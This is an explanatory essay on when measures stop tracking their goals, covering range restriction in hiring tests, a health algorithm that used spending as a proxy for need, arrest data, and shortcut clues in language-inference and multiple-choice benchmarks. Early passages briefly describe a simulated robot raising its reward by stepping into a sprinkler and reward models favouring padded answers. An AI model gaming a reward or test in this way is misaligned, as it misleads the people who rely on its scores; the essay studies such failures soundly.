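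A proxy can also stop tracking the goal abruptly. In Pan and colleagues' simulated motorway junction, small neural networks merged their car into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept main-road traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. A few widely spaced measurements could easily miss such a change.

### Changing one thing at a time

Even a good correlation can come from a shared cause, as it does with short hair and height. An experiment can be a more specific test than a correlation. If the firm gives half its clerks a month of typing practice on unrelated texts, a valid proxy for typing skill should rise in that half. Short hair would fail the equivalent test as a proxy for height.

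The reverse experiment changes something irrelevant and leaves the goal alone. If the firm shows half the applicants the passage a week early, their scores will go up, but they won't type other texts any better. The tomato-watering task has a fault of this kind built in. The simulated robot's true reward depends on how many plants it has watered, but stepping into a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered, raises the proxy without watering any plants. In language datasets, researchers can delete the part of a question that the answer should depend on and see whether a model still answers correctly.

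Finding such a fault does not show when it began to matter. The typing test could be rehearsed from the start, but this did no harm until applicants rehearsed. The sprinkler was also there from the beginning, yet the tomato proxy still correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Gao and colleagues describe two ways a reward model could come to favour long answers. Longer answers may really be better up to some length, or length and quality may both result from having more to say. In either case, padding an answer could raise its score, even though the score had tracked quality well among the answers people originally compared. An irrelevant feature spoils a proxy only to the extent that it varies among the cases, so the investigator also needs to know how much rehearsing or padding there was at the start.

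These experiments are most useful for establishing how a proxy originally behaved if the proxy has not changed since. A fixed dataset, or a reward model that nobody has retrained, gives the same results today as when it was first used, but an interviewer who rates handshakes may have changed habits several times.

### Why a good proxy can look invalid

Suppose a firm has for years hired only the top tenth of applicants on a typing test. It compares its clerks' scores with their performance and finds a correlation of 0.29. The correlation could be this low even if the test has always worked and applicants haven't learned to game it.

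Selecting people on M does not change the slope of the line that relates G to M, or the scatter of G around that line. It does shrink the spread of M, so the same scatter accounts for more of the differences that remain. Let R be the correlation among all applicants, r the correlation among those selected, and u the standard deviation of M among those selected divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. Then

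r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of scores in the top tenth is about 0.41 times that among all applicants. With this ratio as u, a correlation of 0.60 among all applicants becomes 0.60 × 0.41 / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.17), or about 0.29, in the top tenth, even though the test has not got worse. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the same relationship the other way round, for estimating R from r:

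R = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

Both versions assume that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter is the same at every score. Real data often fit these assumptions closely enough. In an example from *Restricted Range*, a statistics lesson, grip strength correlates at 0.63 with a second measure among 147 workers, but at 0.47 among the 73 with the strongest grip. The formula would predict about 0.44 for the stronger group. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt complained of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who were admitted. When one psychology department admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, the scores had validity coefficients of 0.55 to 0.70, considerably higher than researchers usually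 report, according to *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range*.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the correction. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, favour it. They cite a study in which the validity of aptitude scores fell steadily as selection tightened from everybody to the top tenth, while the corrected figures stayed closer to the truth. But they also quote a 1976 conclusion that it is safest not to use such formulas. More recently, the psychologist Paul Sackett has argued that his field has systematically overcorrected, as HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* reports. A researcher who overestimates how strict past selection was can make a mediocre test look good. A correlation of 0.29 among the firm's clerks implies about 0.6 among all applicants if the clerks came from the top tenth, but only about 0.45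 if they came from the top half.

Noise in the measure of the goal also weakens the correlation. If supervisors' ratings of the clerks have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.60 shows up as 0.60 × √0.5, or about 0.42, among all applicants, and as about 0.19 within the top tenth, which begins to resemble the result for the handshake rating. Correcting for these effects leaves a correlation of exactly zero at zero, so in principle it can separate a weakened proxy from one that never tracked the goal. In practice, samples are often too small for this. Among 50 clerks, a proxy unrelated to performance will often show a correlation as large as 0.19 by chance.

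### When there are no earlier data

The correction undoes the effect of selection but not of gaming, because gaming changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In the hiring example, applicants who passed the typing test were 60 percentage points more likely to be good clerks than those who failed in the first year, but only 33 points more likely in the second. Range restriction can't explain the drop, because the firm hired everyone in both years. But the firm can see the drop only if it has figures from the first year.

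Many institutions never had such figures. At a medical school in Hamburg, researchers could compare entrance scores with later results for only 22.7% of applicants, according to *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, because the rest had not enrolled or had produced no results. If applicants have been preparing for a test since it was announced, there is also no earlier group who took it without preparing.

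The manager who arrived in the firm's second year has the same problem. A test that was always weak, taken by applicants who had never heard of it, could produce the same second-year figures as a good test that applicants had rehearsed, so no analysis of those figures can show which happened. Trying a new passage would help, but the manager would still have to assume that the job and the applicants have changed little since the firm first used the old passage.

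## Why are measures adopted that never tracked the goal?

The manager who joined the firm in its second year had no figures from its first year. Researchers who studied a widely used American health-care algorithm, however, could compare the proxy with the goal directly, because they obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

### Spending in place of illness

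Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, on the assumption that they would benefit most, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, and did not use race.

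The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar was large enough to imply a 30% difference in death rates.

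The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child, even if they have insurance. Black patients also have less trust in the health system, on average, and some doctors perceive them differently. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, more of them took up preventive care when the doctor was Black.

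A simple formula shows why better predictions would not have helped. Suppose a year's spending is

M = a + bH − dB

where H is the number of chronic conditions, B is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients, b is the cost of one more condition, and d is the $1,801 gap. If a Black and a White patient have the same spending, the Black patient must have d/b more conditions. If each condition added $2,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the difference would be 0.9 conditions. An algorithm that predicted M perfectly would reproduce this difference in full.

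Simple comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They also made up about 18% of the patients the algorithm selected but only about 12% of the sample, so someone checking those shares might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. Jacobs and Wallach instead treat the 18% as low and as a sign that something was wrong.

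### In what sense spending was invalid

Spending was a useful guide to illness among both Black and White patients, since sicker patients cost more in each group. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own model to predict spending, the top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times as many as a random 3% would have. But spending was misleading for comparing a Black patient with a White one, because it made White patients look sicker relative to Black patients than they were. Similarly, if a clinic used the tape measure that adds two centimetres only on its White patients, they would look too tall in any comparison with Black patients.

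The programme had to make that comparison because it ranked everyone on a single list. Spending was therefore an invalid proxy for this use from the start, even though it correlated with need overall. In Messick's terms, differences in access to care added construct-irrelevant variance to the scores.

The $1,801 gap was in the spending records whether or not anyone trained a model on them, and no patient ran up bills to get into the programme, so this was not a Goodhart effect. Obermeyer and colleagues also ran checks to rule out that the programme had changed patients' health enough to distort the comparison. Health-care costs do reflect other incentives, such as those in billing, but the algorithm did not create them.

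A more generous cut-off would not have removed the bias either. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their share also rose at every other cut-off above the median.

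Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected some of the error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

### Changing the label

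Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
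|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When a model predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients in the group nearly doubled, and the group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions. The increase was smaller than in the simulated swap, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available in advance.

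The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

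The new label is also flawed, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Poor access to care can therefore hide illness as well as reduce spending. If Black patients have more undiagnosed conditions, the true gap was larger than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses will still miss part of it.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Court risk scores such as COMPAS predict new arrests rather than new crimes. Members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Some researchers have therefore preferred to count only arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion.

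Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this alternative in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders, so the bias was the opposite of the one in drug cases. Much of the difference came from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in these cases were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar.

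Arrest rates also differed by crime, from about 29% for rape to 73% for murder, so a score trained on arrests will underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose. Unlike the spending gap, which ran in one direction, the error in arrests varies with the crime and the place. Many victims never go to the police, so nobody has a full record of offences from which to calculate a correction.

Adding information to a model trained on a proxy can make it worse at predicting the goal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there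 to build up the same record. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but crimes worse. The paper shows that, in general, a feature can make predictions of the goal worse when its correlations with the proxy and the goal have opposite signs, given everything else in the model.

They found the same effect in a synthetic version of the health data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of confidential records. A model trained to predict spending from 150 variables found fewer high-need patients than one that used only the 128 variables describing current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. This held for every size of programme they tried. Developers who kept improving their predictions of spending could have made the programme worse at finding sick people, even if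 no patient or doctor changed their behaviour.

### Why people choose such measures

Spending was an easy choice because insurers already record it, in a single unit, for every patient. Manheim writes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that people are tempted to settle for the data they have because better data is expensive to collect. One of his examples is total fat intake, which is easy to understand and which people treated for a time as a measure of an unhealthy diet. But trans fats are harmful, while polyunsaturated fats seem to be beneficial, so the total is a poor measure of diet quality unless one knows which fats it includes. Medical spending also combines very different things. Black patients in the study had lower costs for specialists and surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

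"Rarely" is probably too strong, because a convenient measure can still be valid. The number of chronic conditions was a better measure of need than spending, and it came from records the hospital already had. But if people choose a measure because it is convenient, it will be valid only by luck unless somebody checks.

Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored lower than its competitors, even though illness was the better label, because the top group in the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

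The habit of treating a measure and its goal as the same thing makes the problem harder to see. In a presentation, Mullainathan (2021), a co-author of the health study, asked why the developers had chosen costs over health, and observed that people often use "utilization" and "health" as synonyms. Manheim describes the same habit among managers, who forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and come to treat it as the goal.

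The management scholar Steven Kerr described a related problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward professors mainly for research. Kerr blamed this partly on a fascination with objective criteria and partly on some kinds of work being easier to see than others. His explanation fits the health algorithm's use of spending well. But the harm in his examples depends on people responding to the reward, as when professors give less time to teaching, while the health algorithm selected the wrong patients without anyone responding to it.

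Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted Kerr's title to cover such cases. They argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. One likely reason is that there is no change in behaviour to notice. The hospital's patients behaved as they always had, whereas a university can see its professors' teaching hours fall.

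Another explanation is that people simplify measures until they are easy to read. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that a proxy has to be legible, meaning simple enough to understand and act on, but that making it more legible can make it less faithful to the goal. They call it "proxy pruning" when researchers keep the kinds of validity evidence that are easy to report and neglect the rest, such as whether a test fits a psychological theory.

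The main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social ability. Researchers nearly always add the answers into a single score and often compare the scores of different populations. But several studies have found that the data don't fit the assumption that all the items measure one thing. In a review of many samples, half the estimates of the test's internal consistency fell below the usual standard. A single score is easy to compare across countries, but it may not mean the same thing in each.

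Higgins and colleagues present pruning mainly as making measures more vulnerable once people target them, but their own example suggests that it can make a measure worse before that. If the items never measured a single ability in some population, the total was a poor measure there from its first use. In the health case, pruning can explain why developers wanted one number instead of a full description of a patient's health, but not why they chose dollars, since a count of chronic conditions is just as easy to read.

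### When the goal is at fault

In all these explanations, the goal was clear and someone picked a poor measure of it. Manheim describes another possibility, that the goal itself is incoherent. A committee whose members want different things may settle on a metric that serves none of them. Education is supposed to prepare students for work, make them curious, produce informed citizens and lead to satisfying lives. These aims can conflict, and the results take decades to appear, so grades are unlikely to track them all. The problem may be worse for very abstract goals such as justice or liberty, which have many possible measures but perhaps none that everyone who values them would accept.

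A reward that seems misguided can also make sense when an organization's goals conflict. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that what looks like folly may be a way of doing so. On this view, changing the measure won't help much, because any measure that fits one goal will fail the other.

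The health programme was supposed to save money as well as help sick people, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made predicting costs a reasonable choice. But total spending was a poor proxy even for the savings. Programmes of this kind do not reduce costs overall, and they increase some, such as primary care costs. They can save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5% of these avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. It also selected more Black patients and captured more chronic illness, so a better label than total costs was available for either goal.

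Need could be measured well enough to show that spending was biased, although health has no single exact measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. People could reasonably disagree about how to weigh diabetes against kidney disease, but at the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients on every measure in the study. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that "patient benefit" might be contested, but they note that most of these algorithms use a clearly stated version of it, which is that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. That assumption could be wrong, since the programme may not be able to help some very sick patients. Neither spending nor a count of illnesses measures how much a patient would gain from a place in the programme.

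Lung-cancer screening is a better example of a faulty goal. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) describe using spending to measure need as "label bias", meaning that the target is mismeasured. They also discuss models that help decide whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict who will get the disease, and another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live, so the model that predicts years added may give a Black patient lower priority than a White patient with the same risk of cancer. That model has the right label if the aim is to add as many years of life as possible, but the wrong one if the aim is to find cancers or to avoid penalizing people for other hardships. Better data on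 patients would not settle which label to use, because the disagreement is about what screening is for.

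## Did language-understanding benchmarks measure inference?

Researchers could check medical spending against patients' diagnoses and blood tests. Nobody has a comparable record of how well a language model understands what it reads, so developers rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. One widely studied kind tests natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that at least three people are on the dock, contradicts the claim that she is not taking money for any of her sticks, and is neutral on whether she is selling them to provide for her family.

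Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that the task isolates sentence understanding. To do it well, a model has to handle quantities, tense, belief and ambiguity, but it needs no other difficult skill. The goal is the ability to work out what follows from a text, and the proxy is the percentage of sentence pairs a model labels correctly.

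### Sentences written to order

The bamboo example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the example in their instructions, the original caption described two dogs running through a field. The true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one described puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one described pets sitting on a couch.

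The labels were reliable. When four other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of them. Williams and colleagues used much the same method for MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls.

Inventing false captions is tedious, and workers found quick ways to do it. They could add "not" or "nobody", or say that the person in the photo was asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, counted which words went with which label. Contradictions mentioned cats unusually often, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. True captions tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", perhaps because the example in the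 instructions did. Neutral captions were longer and often added a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts because they come from the people who wrote the data. A model can use them to predict the label without the intended skill.

Williams and colleagues had noticed one of these patterns when they released MultiNLI. Contradictions made up 48% of the pairs containing a negation, compared with about a third of all pairs.

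### Answering without the premise

To measure how well the clues predicted the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. It counted words and pairs of adjacent words. If the hypotheses contained no clues, it could do no better than always giving the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) independently reports the same experiment with a neural network that reads words in order. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each classifier labelled correctly.

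| Dataset | Most common label | Word counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label, and its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had written to fit an assigned label. Some of the gains on other datasets were more legitimate. In one dataset, the network correctly accepted that "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign, which takes some knowledge of the world. In SNLI, some labels could be predicted just from crowd workers' word choices. The word "nobody" occurred 52 times in the hypotheses the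 researchers counted, each time in a contradiction.

### Word overlap

Other clues appear only when a model compares the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, noticed that when every word of a MultiNLI hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from it. In the training data, 2,158 such pairs fit this rule and 261 break it. A model that had learned the rule would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge".

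McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 pairs of this kind, half of which break the rule, and called the test HANS. It also covers two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete phrase or clause within it. They trained four models on MultiNLI and then tested them on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS pairs that fit the rule | HANS pairs that break it |
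|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse of each sentence) | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT (learned from a large body of text first) | 84% | 97% | 12% |

The models nearly always answered that the hypothesis followed. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

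A second experiment is stronger evidence against MultiNLI as a measure of inference. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%, but its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement on HANS was probably memorized templates, since BERT still failed on some kinds of sentence that were left out of the extra training. Even so, a MultiNLI score of 84% doesn't show whether a model can usually identify who paid whom.

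### Newer models

Models like BERT, which dates from 2018, still fail HANS unless they are trained differently. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 52.4% overall, and a method meant to stop it relying on surface clues raised this to 65.0%. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs.

Current large language models usually answer such questions without training on the particular dataset. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight of them on sentences with every noun deleted, so that "The actor paid the judge" became "The paid the". Qwen3.8-27B labelled 88.9% of the intact MultiNLI pairs correctly. Without nouns, it kept 63% of its margin over guessing, for an accuracy of about 68%. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, it kept only 29% of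 its margin. Every model that answered directly lost more on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

The models might have seen MultiNLI in training and remembered the answers. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For some pairs, they had other language models write hypotheses by following MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For others, they ruled out the best-known clues. When they deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. Deleting function words such as "not" instead reversed this difference. Current models can therefore still use the old clues, even on pairs they have never seen.

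### Faulty from the start, or spoiled by training?

SNLI contained these clues on the day of its release, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Counting words is enough to find them, and the workers who left them had no interest in any model's score. In Messick's terms, the clues are a source of irrelevant easiness.

But the clues help only a reader who has learned them. Someone who has never seen SNLI has no reason to think that a mention of a cat signals a contradiction, so their score reflects how well they compare the two sentences. The clues distort a score only after a model has been trained to get as many labels right as possible by any means. That looks like Goodhart's law, as in the typing test.

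Unlike SNLI, the typing test had a first year in which nobody had rehearsed the passage. SNLI's 550,152 training pairs contained the same clues as its test pairs. Bowman and colleagues had made the dataset that large so that neural networks could learn from it, and any model trained on it as they intended was also trained on the clues. In the paper that introduced SNLI, a simple classifier that used the words of the hypothesis among its features already scored 78.2%. From the first published results, SNLI accuracy overstated how well trained models could do inference. Their scores had never reflected inference alone, so training did not spoil a measure that had once been valid.

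How much this mattered depends on how people used the scores. They were a poor guide to how close models had come to human readers. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa, a 2019 model, scored 92.6% on SNLI, while people scored 88.1%. Yet related models failed to identify who had paid whom.

The scores were more useful for comparing models. Gururangan and colleagues tested three models separately on the SNLI pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. From the weakest model to the strongest, overall accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.5%, and accuracy on those harder pairs rose from 69.4% to 72.7%. If the models had improved only by using the clues better, accuracy on the harder pairs should not have risen. The HANS results are less reassuring, because SPINN had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four models but came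 second on the pairs that break the overlap rule. Both comparisons include too few models to settle how well the rankings held up.

### What a missing premise can prove

A model that could answer without the premise may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A learner who sees only part of each example has to use the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

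Researchers took pairs that a simpler model had solved from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept giving the old labels, which were now all wrong. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test.

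So RoBERTa was using the premises, although the clues may explain some of the lost accuracy. The model did worst, at 42%, on neutral pairs that editing had turned into entailments. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and data.

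It is equally risky to conclude that a dataset is clean because a hypothesis-only model fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can label every example correctly without inferring anything. The overlap rule is a less artificial example, since nobody could find it from the hypotheses alone.

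Feng and colleagues also found a subtler clue in SNLI itself. When a hypothesis-only model was also shown the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the noun "camera", for example, the model correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children with cameras in similar training captions were usually smiling. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader, though a person who knows how children behave in front of cameras might make the same guess.

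### Filtering and rewriting

Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the pairs a hypothesis-only model can solve to repair a benchmark can create new clues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a clue that a pair is not a contradiction. Deletion would also remove some real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

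Le Bras and colleagues used a more general filter called AFLite. It splits the data at random many times, trains simple classifiers on one part and records how often they correctly label each pair in the other part. It then removes the most predictable pairs and starts again. On SNLI, this reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000.

| | Original SNLI | SNLI after filtering |
|---|---|---|
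| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the fall, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random 92,000 pairs. The filter removed some harmful clues. After training on a less strictly filtered set, RoBERTa's accuracy on one group of rule-breaking HANS pairs rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. But the hypothesis-only model was still more accurate than the one in three expected from guessing. The lower human score also suggests that the filter removed some pairs that were just easy.

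The size of the drop also depended on which model supplied the filter's features. RoBERTa scored 78.9% after filtering with an older model, 71.4% with BERT and 62.6% with RoBERTa itself. None of these scores measures only RoBERTa's ability at inference, because each partly depends on how closely RoBERTa resembles the model that supplied the features.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend rewriting test items by hand. A dataset's creators make small changes to an item that usually change the correct answer but leave any clues to the original answer in place. For example, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. For many datasets, one person can write about 1,000 such items in a week. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the new items, by up to 25%.

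The method can expose a model that relies on clues, but only if experts think of the right changes. A model that passes may still be wrong on variations nobody wrote.

### Answering from the options alone

Researchers can run a similar test on multiple-choice benchmarks by hiding the question and showing a model only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), this test gave 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, where guessing would score 10%. The study also found that using language models to write the options seems to make the correct answer easier to pick out without the question.

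Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. On ARC, a test of school science, GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time without seeing the question, about twice the rate expected from guessing. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, a few models that answered immediately did about as well without the question as with it. Seeing the question made more difference when they reasoned first.

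The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for their ARC answers. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. The explanations may not show how the models chose their answers. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although no guess matched a question word for word.

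A model that sees only the answer options and rules one out because spiders don't eat grass is using knowledge that a science test is supposed to measure. Success without the question is therefore weaker evidence against a benchmark than success without the premise was against SNLI. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives another reason to distinguish shortcuts from other ways of answering without the question. Models did slightly worse on items it flagged for shortcuts than on other items, but much better on items they could answer from the options alone, whether or not they used a shortcut.

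Question writers can remove some of the superficial clues. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, a Gemini model correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

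## Do current AI benchmarks measure what their names say?

Natural language inference is a narrow skill with a fairly clear definition. Developers now also report scores for reasoning, knowledge, safety and bias, which are much harder to define. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts complaints by several scholars, including Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues in 2021, that computer scientists seldom define what they want to measure or check that they have measured it.

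For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 37% of the articles relied on a contested definition, and another 22% gave none. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

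The reviewers were fairly generous about what counted as evidence, and could accept an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately. The figures also describe only what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid without published evidence.

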